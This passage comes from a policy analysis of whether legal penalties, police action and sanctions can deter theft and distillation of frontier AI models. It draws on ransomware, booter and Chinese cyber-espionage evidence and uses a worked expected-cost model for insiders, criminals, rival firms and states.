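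*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) studied a bigger campaign. In December 2022 the FBI seized the domains of the 48 largest booters, and in May 2023 police seized 13 more. British police also set up fake booters that warned anyone who registered. Attacks fell by 20 to 40 percent after the first seizures but recovered within about six weeks. That fall may be partly seasonal, because attacks often drop around Christmas. The second round had no clear effect. Just over half of the booters from the first round came back, typically within a day, but their new sites had 80 to 90 percent fewer visitors.

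The campaign did make people more afraid. HackForums users discussed the risk of arrest more seriously than they had five years earlier, when they mostly dismissed the British police as unskilled. Twenty-three of the 48 booters in the first round never returned, and chat messages show that some operators meant to quit because they expected more police action.

A teenager buying a $10 attack has little in common with someone stealing a frontier model, who surely knows it is a crime. The results may be more relevant to distillation, because some engineers probably believe that training on a competitor's outputs is standard practice, and a clear legal warning might change their minds. The proxy services that sell access to American models are also rather like booters, because many customers depend on a few suppliers. They seem to recover just as quickly, since they replaced banned Claude accounts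 within hours.

### Do ransomware groups stop after police action?

Ransomware groups are a closer comparison, because they run professional operations for large sums and many of their members live where Western police can't arrest them. *What To Do Against Ransomware?*, by Meurs, Hoheisel and colleagues, covers 12,250 victims whom 134 groups had named on their websites by March 2024. It identifies 17 interventions, mostly by police, against groups that were still active. The groups carried on in eight cases, stopped in seven and changed their names in two.

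Seven out of 17 is weaker evidence than it seems, because the authors tested it against zero, as if none of the groups would have stopped without police action. Ransomware groups often disappear anyway. The paper cites an estimate that the average strain lasted only 70 days in 2022. Measuring the effect of police action would require comparing these groups with similar ones that the police left alone.

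The groups that carried on tended to name fewer victims afterwards, but the difference was not statistically significant. One of them, Cl0p, named 66 victims before police arrested six people linked to it in June 2021, and 464 after. Those arrested allegedly laundered the group's money, so the hackers may still have felt safe.

The largest operation was against LockBit, which had been the most widely used ransomware in the world. From February 2024, police seized its servers, arrested two people in Poland and Ukraine, froze more than 200 cryptocurrency accounts and obtained over 7,000 keys for unlocking victims' files, according to ODNI's *Worldwide Ransomware 2024*, a US intelligence summary. *Inside LockBit* (2025) cites an estimate that the group's revenue fell by almost 80 percent. But LockBit survived, and Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q1 2026* lists it among four groups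 that together claimed 41 percent of all victims in early 2026. According to the same report, hackers often leave a group that police have disrupted and join its competitors.

Total ransom payments fell by about 35 percent in 2024, from $1.25 billion to $813 million, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments drop for first time in years following law enforcement disruptions*. Chainalysis, which tracks the payments, later found more payments and raised the 2024 total to $892 million. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* gives a first estimate of $820 million for 2025, which Chainalysis expects to rise to about $900 million. Meanwhile, claimed attacks rose by 50 percent, and only 28 percent of victims paid, a record low.

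Attacks increased while payments fell, which suggests that victims changed their behavior more than criminals did. If fear of punishment were the main cause of the drop in payments, we would expect fewer attacks. Chainalysis partly credits companies that have become better at recovering and regulators who discourage payment. It thinks police action also helped by breaking large groups into smaller ones, many of which use badly written software.

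The LockBit result may not apply to AI theft. A ransomware group that loses its servers attacks less because it can't operate, whether or not it fears punishment. It also needs to keep finding new victims, so police get many chances to disrupt it. Someone who copies a model's weights only has to succeed once, and seizing their servers afterwards may not recover every copy.

### Do companies respond to stronger trade secret law?

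No study seems to have measured whether companies steal fewer secrets when the law gets tougher. Economists have compared US states that strengthened their trade secret laws at different times, but they have mostly looked at research spending and how often employees change jobs.

Lawsuit counts are an unreliable measure of theft because a rise could mean either that companies are stealing more or that a stronger law has made it worthwhile for victims to sue. For example, we would expect more federal cases after the Defend Trade Secrets Act passed in 2016, even if the amount of theft stayed the same.

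Individual cases show that companies respond to a penalty that is immediate and almost certain. Hytera gave up its Shenzhen lawsuit once the fines of $1 million a day began, but it resisted paying a much larger judgment for years, while it could still hope to reduce it on appeal. However, the court that imposed the fines could easily see whether Hytera was obeying its order, whereas a company that secretly uses a competitor's code is more likely to go unnoticed.

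Public accusations without a penalty seem to achieve less. Seven months after Anthropic accused DeepSeek and Moonshot of distilling its models, American security agencies accused them again. The agencies may have been describing some of the same conduct, so this is not a clean test. Still, it is what one would expect from the research on certainty, because the firms could see that they would be identified but the US government had given them little reason to expect a penalty.

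### Did American threats reduce Chinese hacking?

On September 25, 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping each promised that their government would not hack companies to steal secrets for economic gain or knowingly help anyone else do so. This pledge is probably the best evidence that threats can change how a state behaves.

The United States had been increasing pressure on China for more than a year. In May 2014 it charged five officers of the People's Liberation Army, China's military, with hacking American companies, the first time it had charged foreign officials with commercial hacking. In April 2015 Obama signed an order allowing sanctions on foreign hackers, and by late August newspapers reported that his administration was preparing to use it against Chinese companies. A week before Xi's visit, Obama told business leaders that he was preparing measures that would significantly strain relations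 if China did not change.

The security company FireEye tracked 72 groups that it believed were based in China or working for Chinese interests. Its report *Redline Drawn* (2016) counted 262 successful break-ins by these groups from early 2013 to mid-2016, 182 of them in the United States. The monthly number fell from over 70 in April 2014 to 40 in July 2015 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less*. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that American security executives and government advisers thought China was keeping its word.

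The pledge can't explain the whole fall, because nearly half of it had happened by July 2015. The threats explain it better. The decline began around the time of the charges against the army officers, and NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in the US* reports that the steepest drop came in the summer before the agreement, when sanctions were starting to look likely. Some members of the Obama administration took the fall as proof that their pressure had worked, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks*.

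But Xi was also reorganising the military at the time, bringing its scattered hacking units under central control and punishing officials who used state resources for their own purposes. Officers who had been hacking companies on the side would have had to stop even if the United States had done nothing. Both explanations could be partly right. Lawfare raised the possibility that American exposure of the army's hackers helped Xi make changes he already wanted.

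The hackers may also have become harder to detect. After a report in late 2014 exposed a tool that one group relied on, the group replaced many of its tools and added ways of avoiding detection. FireEye could count only the break-ins it knew about, mostly from its own customers and investigations. Victims can take months or years to discover a break-in, so a count like this understates the most recent months. For example, it leaves out any break-in from May 2016 that was discovered in 2017. This delay probably exaggerates the final drop to fewer than five, but it matters less for the decline in 2014.

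Some of the hacking continued. Between September 2015 and June 2016, FireEye saw 13 groups break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. In April and May 2016, three groups broke into the networks of four companies that made semiconductors or the chemicals used to produce them, although FireEye didn't see them take any data. The Cipher Brief's *Why Beijing Is Curbing Industrial Spying on the West* describes the fall in operations against American intellectual property as steep but incomplete.

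Any restraint doesn't seem to have lasted. In December 2018 American prosecutors charged two hackers linked to China's Ministry of State Security with a long campaign against companies that manage other firms' computer systems, and the Justice Department accused China of violating its pledge. Xu Zewei, the contractor extradited from Italy, is accused of stealing COVID-19 research for the same ministry in 2020. The pledge also covered only theft by computer, and in 2017 the ministry was pursuing GE's engine technology by befriending a GE engineer.

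The episode is still some evidence that a state will respond to a threat that is specific, costly and imminent. China wanted Xi's visit to go well and could still avoid the sanctions, which Obama had not yet imposed. A government that shelves sanctions to protect a trade truce, as the US reportedly did after Salt Typhoon, loses much of that leverage.

It would be harder to repeat this success with frontier AI. The pledge relied on the distinction between commercial and security spying, which frontier models blur. If Chinese hackers really cut their break-ins by 90 percent, that greatly helped companies that had been losing designs every month. A similar cut would protect a frontier developer less, because it could lose its most valuable model in a single break-in.

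### Why deterrence is so hard to measure

All these studies depend on crimes that somebody noticed or admitted to. Suppose hackers carry out 100 thefts a year and victims discover half of them. If a new penalty makes the hackers more careful and victims then discover only a quarter, recorded thefts fall from 50 to 25, although the penalty hasn't prevented any. Recorded thefts can also rise while actual thefts fall, if companies improve their monitoring. The problem is worse for stolen data than for ransomware, since a company will almost certainly notice that its files are locked.

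Attackers also tend to face several penalties close together. LockBit lost servers, money and members in the same campaign, and China faced criminal charges, bad publicity and the threat of sanctions within about two years. Even if the combination worked, researchers can't tell which penalties a government should use again.

A takedown can also look more effective than it was because police usually go after unusually active criminals, and a group at its peak will often decline anyway. Meurs and colleagues found that ransomware groups with more victims were more likely to face an intervention.

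There are too few known thefts of frontier AI for this kind of research. The Cambridge team could detect a 21 percent fall in attacks because there were tens of thousands every week, but there is still no confirmed theft of the finished weights of a leading closed model. Fear of punishment may be one reason, but so may good security, a lack of serious attempts, or a failure to discover thefts that did happen.

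Suppose that, without any deterrence, thieves would steal a frontier AI model once a year on average, at random times. There would still be a 37 percent chance of no thefts in a given year, so one year without a theft after a new law would be weak evidence that the law worked. Three years without a theft would be stronger evidence, because the chance of that happening without deterrence would be 5 percent, assuming that companies would discover every theft.

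## What do the differences amount to in numbers, and what could change them?

The table below uses the deterrence model to compare all four kinds of attacker. An attacker's expected cost is the chance of being identified, times the chance that a penalty can reach them, times how much the penalty would hurt. The figures are invented. They combine all of an attacker's penalties into one, and assume that the theft succeeds and costs nothing to carry out.

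| Attacker | Attribution | Reach | Loss | Expected cost | Gain | Deterred? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider | 0.5 | 0.9 | $5 million | $2.25 million | $3 million | No |
| Criminal in a non-extradition state | 0.5 | 0.05 | $5 million | $0.125 million | $3 million | No |
| Rival firm within reach of courts | 0.4 | 0.8 | $1 billion | $320 million | $200 million | Yes |
| State | 0.7 | 0.3 | $100 million | $21 million | $2 billion | No |

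Only the rival firm expects to lose by stealing. The insider's expected cost is $750,000 less than the gain. The criminal's expected cost would have to be 24 times higher to match the gain, and the state's about 95 times higher. The insider and the criminal differ only in reach, but that difference makes the insider's expected cost 18 times the criminal's.

### Changing one number at a time

Increasing the probability of identifying the insider from 0.5 to 0.8 raises the insider's expected cost to $3.6 million, which is enough to deter the theft. The same improvement has almost no effect on the other kinds of thief. Even if investigators always identified the thief, the expected cost would be only $0.25 million for the criminal and $30 million for the state.

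The next table shows what each input would have to be for deterrence to work, with the others unchanged. "Impossible" means that even a probability of 1 would not be enough.

| Attacker | Attribution | Reach | Loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider | Above 0.67 | Impossible | Above $6.7 million | Below $2.25 million |
| Criminal in a non-extradition state | Impossible | Impossible | Above $120 million | Below $0.125 million |
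| Rival firm within reach of courts | Above 0.25 | Above 0.5 | Above $625 million | Below $320 million |
| State | Impossible | Impossible | Above $9.5 billion | Below $21 million |

Perfect extradition alone would not deter this criminal, because half of such thieves would still go unidentified and the expected cost would be $2.5 million. Investigators would also have to identify more of them. At today's reach, though, raising the probability of attribution by 0.1 adds only $25,000 to the criminal's expected cost, compared with $450,000 to the insider's.

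### Which results survive other figures?

The result for the criminal doesn't change if reach is 0.31, the share of Russians in Lypko's data who were eventually caught. The expected cost is then $775,000, still far below $3 million. That would deter a theft worth $500,000, though, so a hacker who likes to travel might turn down smaller jobs.

Whether the theft pays for the state depends on the size of the penalty. It would still pay if the gain were cut to $500 million. If reach stayed at 0.3, a trade measure that cost the state $20 billion would raise its expected cost to $4.2 billion, which would deter it. But a government is less likely to impose a penalty that would also hurt its own economy. If reach fell to 0.1, the expected cost would be $1.4 billion and the theft would pay again.

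The firm's result is less certain than it looks. A loss the size of Uber's $245 million settlement with Waymo would lower the expected cost to $78 million, below the gain. Hytera's civil award and criminal fine total roughly $680 million, and a loss of that size would make the expected cost $218 million, barely more than the gain. This is only a rough check because those companies stole different things. Proof matters as much as the size of the penalty. If the owner of a secret could show only one time in five that a rival had used it, the expected cost would be $160 million and the firm would steal.

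Among insiders, an engineer who stands to gain $2 million is already deterred, but one who plans to move abroad anyway may have so little to lose that even the certainty of being identified would not deter them.

### What the model leaves out

The members of a group want different things, so a measure may deter some of them and not others. One that fails to deter the typical insider may still prevent some thefts. If insiders' gains are spread evenly between $1 million and $5 million, an expected cost of $2.25 million deters about 31 percent of them, and $3.6 million deters 65 percent.

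People in the same company or country also face different incentives. A manager might expect a $2 million bonus for catching up with a competitor, and estimate that using stolen code would cost him $400,000 on average. He has a reason to use the code even though his company loses on average. Similarly, an intelligence service gets the stolen model while exporters in the same country suffer the sanctions.

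Some of the inputs can hardly be priced. A state that believes a model will decide a future war may put no upper limit on its value. Experts can disagree wildly even about the value of ordinary commercial secrets. Yu Xue, a scientist at the drug company GSK, took about 200 documents for a company she had helped found in China. According to the appeals court's opinion in *United States of America v. Yu Xue*, the government's expert put the intended loss at more than $1 billion and the defence put it at zero.

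### Identifying more thieves

Attribution is the input that developers can control most, and it also matters most for insiders. Software that recognises a document's text, not only its labels, would have had a better chance of detecting what Linwei Ding was copying. Companies can also keep access logs for longer than the year and a half that Ding went unnoticed, and fully investigate suspicious uploads before closing the case.

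An attacker who fails at one company may try another, so companies can help each other by sharing information about attacks. In *AI Security Priorities*, experts ranked better sharing of information about incidents second in importance among their proposals. They found that developers often don't learn of a failure at another developer until it happens again.

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) describes how intelligence agencies could share warnings with AI developers. An intelligence agency writes a version of the warning that leaves out its secret sources. One lead agency passes it to the developers, who search their systems and report back, even if they find nothing. The lead agency then removes the names, combines the results and shares them. The paper also warns that companies have ignored many earlier government sharing schemes, and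 that too much information can bury the useful parts.

*Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a bill that would have NIST, the federal standards agency, help companies counter distillation. Developers can often identify distillers already, so the guidance would probably be more useful for stopping them.

*AI Security Priorities* notes that the US government can generally trace major cyber operations but finds it harder to offer proof that the public will believe. If a state accused of stealing frontier AI denies it, allies may hesitate to join in sanctions.

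### Getting a penalty to the thief

Prompt reporting to the police can matter more than any change in the law. If an insider gets to a country that won't extradite him, as Ding almost did, the chance that the law can reach him drops from 0.9 to 0.05, and his expected cost falls from $2.25 million to $0.125 million. A company may prefer to investigate quietly before reporting, to avoid embarrassment or to keep agents out of its systems, but each day of delay gives the suspect more time to leave.

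New extradition treaties would not override Russia's constitutional ban on extraditing its citizens. American prosecutors can achieve more by working with the countries where suspects go on holiday. They also have to choose between keeping charges secret, which makes an arrest abroad more likely, and publishing them, which immediately takes away the suspect's freedom to travel. If that freedom is worth $300,000 to the criminal in the table, publishing the charges adds $150,000 to his expected cost. This more than doubles his expected cost, but the total is still far too low to deter him.

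Sanctions are the main way to raise reach for a firm outside the jurisdiction of American courts. If the rival firm in the table were outside that jurisdiction and its reach fell to 0.1, its expected cost would be $40 million and stealing would pay. A firm that distils a model is easier to identify, however. With attribution close to 1, any reach above 0.2 would deter it, so the government would not have to punish every case. The model theft bill in Congress could help by requiring officials to name distillers and vote on listing them.

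For states, *AI Security Priorities* puts a national deterrence strategy at the top of its list. The government would decide in advance how to respond to the theft of model weights, set this out in a detailed and largely classified document, and publish a shorter, vaguer warning. According to the paper, no office is responsible for this yet.

A plan agreed in advance could make retaliation more likely, since officials would not have to start arguing about it in the middle of trade talks. But raising the state's reach from 0.3 to 0.9 gives an expected cost of only $63 million, so the plan would also need much larger penalties, which risk escalation. According to the paper, publicly declaring AI companies off limits could also advertise how valuable and vulnerable they are. And if a threat is not carried out, other states could learn to ignore the next one.

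### Proving what a secret was worth

What an insider can expect to lose depends partly on the sentence, which in turn depends on the financial loss the judge accepts. In Yu Xue's case, the government put the loss at over $1 billion. That figure would have led to a recommended sentence of life imprisonment, although her plea agreement capped the term at ten years. The judge found an intended loss of zero and sentenced her to eight months.

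The appeals court agreed with that judge. It held that a secret's development cost counts as the intended loss only if the thief meant to cause a loss of that size. It isn't enough that the thief wanted to profit from the secret or created a risk that the owner would lose money. An appeals court in Chicago had taken the same approach to stolen trading software. These rulings don't bind courts in California, but they weaken the argument that a thief's sentence should reflect the full cost of training a stolen model.

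A developer that wants the thief to get a long prison sentence therefore needs more than its accounts. It can give prosecutors evidence of lost sales, of what customers pay for the model, and of the thief's plans to take those customers. In a 2019 case, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia accepted a calculation based on market share and put the intended loss at $1.05 million. With no other adjustments, a loss of that size gives a sentencing range of 33 to 41 months.

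The U.S. Sentencing Commission (2026) has made its sentencing rules more lenient by raising the thresholds in its loss table to account for inflation. Under the amendment, due to take effect on November 1, 2026, the $35 million loss that Peter Williams admitted would give a range of 63–78 months, down from 78–97. For a loss of $78 million, the reported cost of training GPT-4, the range would fall from 97–121 months to 78–97.

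The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Prison and Sentencing Impact Assessments for 2026 Guideline Amendments* (2026) estimates that the change would have affected 23 percent of theft and fraud cases in 2024, cutting the average sentence in those cases from 35 months to 28. The shorter sentences would probably weaken deterrence only slightly. If prison accounts for $2 million of the insider's $5 million loss, a 20 percent shorter sentence reduces the expected cost from $2.25 million to $2.07 million.

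In *Sentencing Economic Espionage in an Era of Great Power Competition*, Lifhits (2024) proposes dropping the loss calculation for secrets taken abroad. Judges would start from a fixed offence level and add to it if the thief meant to benefit a foreign power or took technology from a sensitive sector. Prosecutors would no longer have to estimate the secret's value, and thieves like Xue could not get a short sentence just because their company never sold anything.

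The current rules already contain a weak version of this. According to JD Supra, they add two levels if the thief knew or intended that the secret would leave the United States, and four if it would benefit a foreign government. When the judge finds no loss, the two-level increase leaves the range at zero to six months. The increase for helping a foreign government brings a minimum level with a range of 15 to 21 months, but prosecutors could not prove that link in Ding's case.

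Lifhits argues that companies in China are private "in name only", so stealing for one of them is stealing for the state. Taken literally, this means an engineer who steals to get rich in Shanghai would count as a spy. A fixed starting level could also lead courts to punish someone who took a few outdated files almost as severely as someone who took a model's weights, unless the extra levels for sensitive technology were defined carefully.

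The Commission has not adopted anything like this. The law firm Steptoe (2026) reports that the Commission put off a proposal to consider non-economic harm, but the examples given were emotional trauma, damage to reputation and invasion of privacy rather than harm to national security.

Longer prison sentences might still deter some insiders, because the current ones are so short. Doubling the prison part of the insider's loss would raise the expected cost to $3.15 million, just above the gain. But research on other crimes suggests that a higher chance of getting caught would work better.

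### What these measures cost honest staff

Government vetting of AI companies' staff is one of the more popular proposals and among the most likely to harm innocent people. *AI Security Priorities* suggests repeatedly checking the finances, foreign contacts and travel of people with access to sensitive work. Mitch and colleagues note that only US citizens can get a formal security clearance, so requiring one would shut out many of the field's best researchers. The government could run narrower checks on foreign nationals, but it would need new legal powers, and the agency responsible already has a large backlog.

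Even an accurate check would mostly flag innocent people, because spies are rare. Suppose 5 of an industry's 5,000 researchers would steal for a foreign government, and a check flags 80 percent of them and 2 percent of everyone else. It would flag 4 of the 5, along with about 100 innocent people. If the check counts relatives abroad as a warning sign, most of those 100 will be immigrants or their children.

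Such suspicion has done damage before. In 2022, the US Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a campaign against Chinese economic espionage, after critics said it had unfairly targeted scientists of Chinese descent. Suspicion can also make companies less safe, because an engineer under pressure from a foreign intelligence service is less likely to tell an employer who already distrusts him.

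Vetting would also miss many thieves. Mitch and colleagues warn that checks aimed at espionage and terrorism may not detect someone who steals for money. Vetting would probably have found nothing on Ding when he began copying files. Williams, a former intelligence employee, had presumably passed stricter checks than most AI companies could carry out.

Closer monitoring has drawbacks. Staff may object to software that reads everything they write, or move their conversations to where the company keeps no record. Limiting who can see which work protects secrets, but *AI Security Priorities* acknowledges that excessive restrictions can slow research and put off talented recruits.

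Tougher action against people who change jobs could discourage honest engineers from moving. A former employer may struggle to tell their general skills from its secrets, or may sue mainly to frighten other employees out of leaving. Companies that fear such lawsuits may stop hiring from rivals, which would hold down pay and slow the spread of legitimate know-how.

False accusations also weaken deterrence, because a would-be thief weighs how much more he risks by stealing than by leaving with nothing. At an attribution of 0.8, the insider in the table expects to lose $3.6 million by stealing. Suppose an honest engineer who changes jobs has a 15 percent chance of being wrongly blamed, with the same reach and loss. He expects to lose $675,000 without stealing anything, so stealing adds only $2.925 million, less than the $3 million gain. A company that checks departing engineers' devices can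 reduce the risk of false blame by giving the engineers a written record of what it found.
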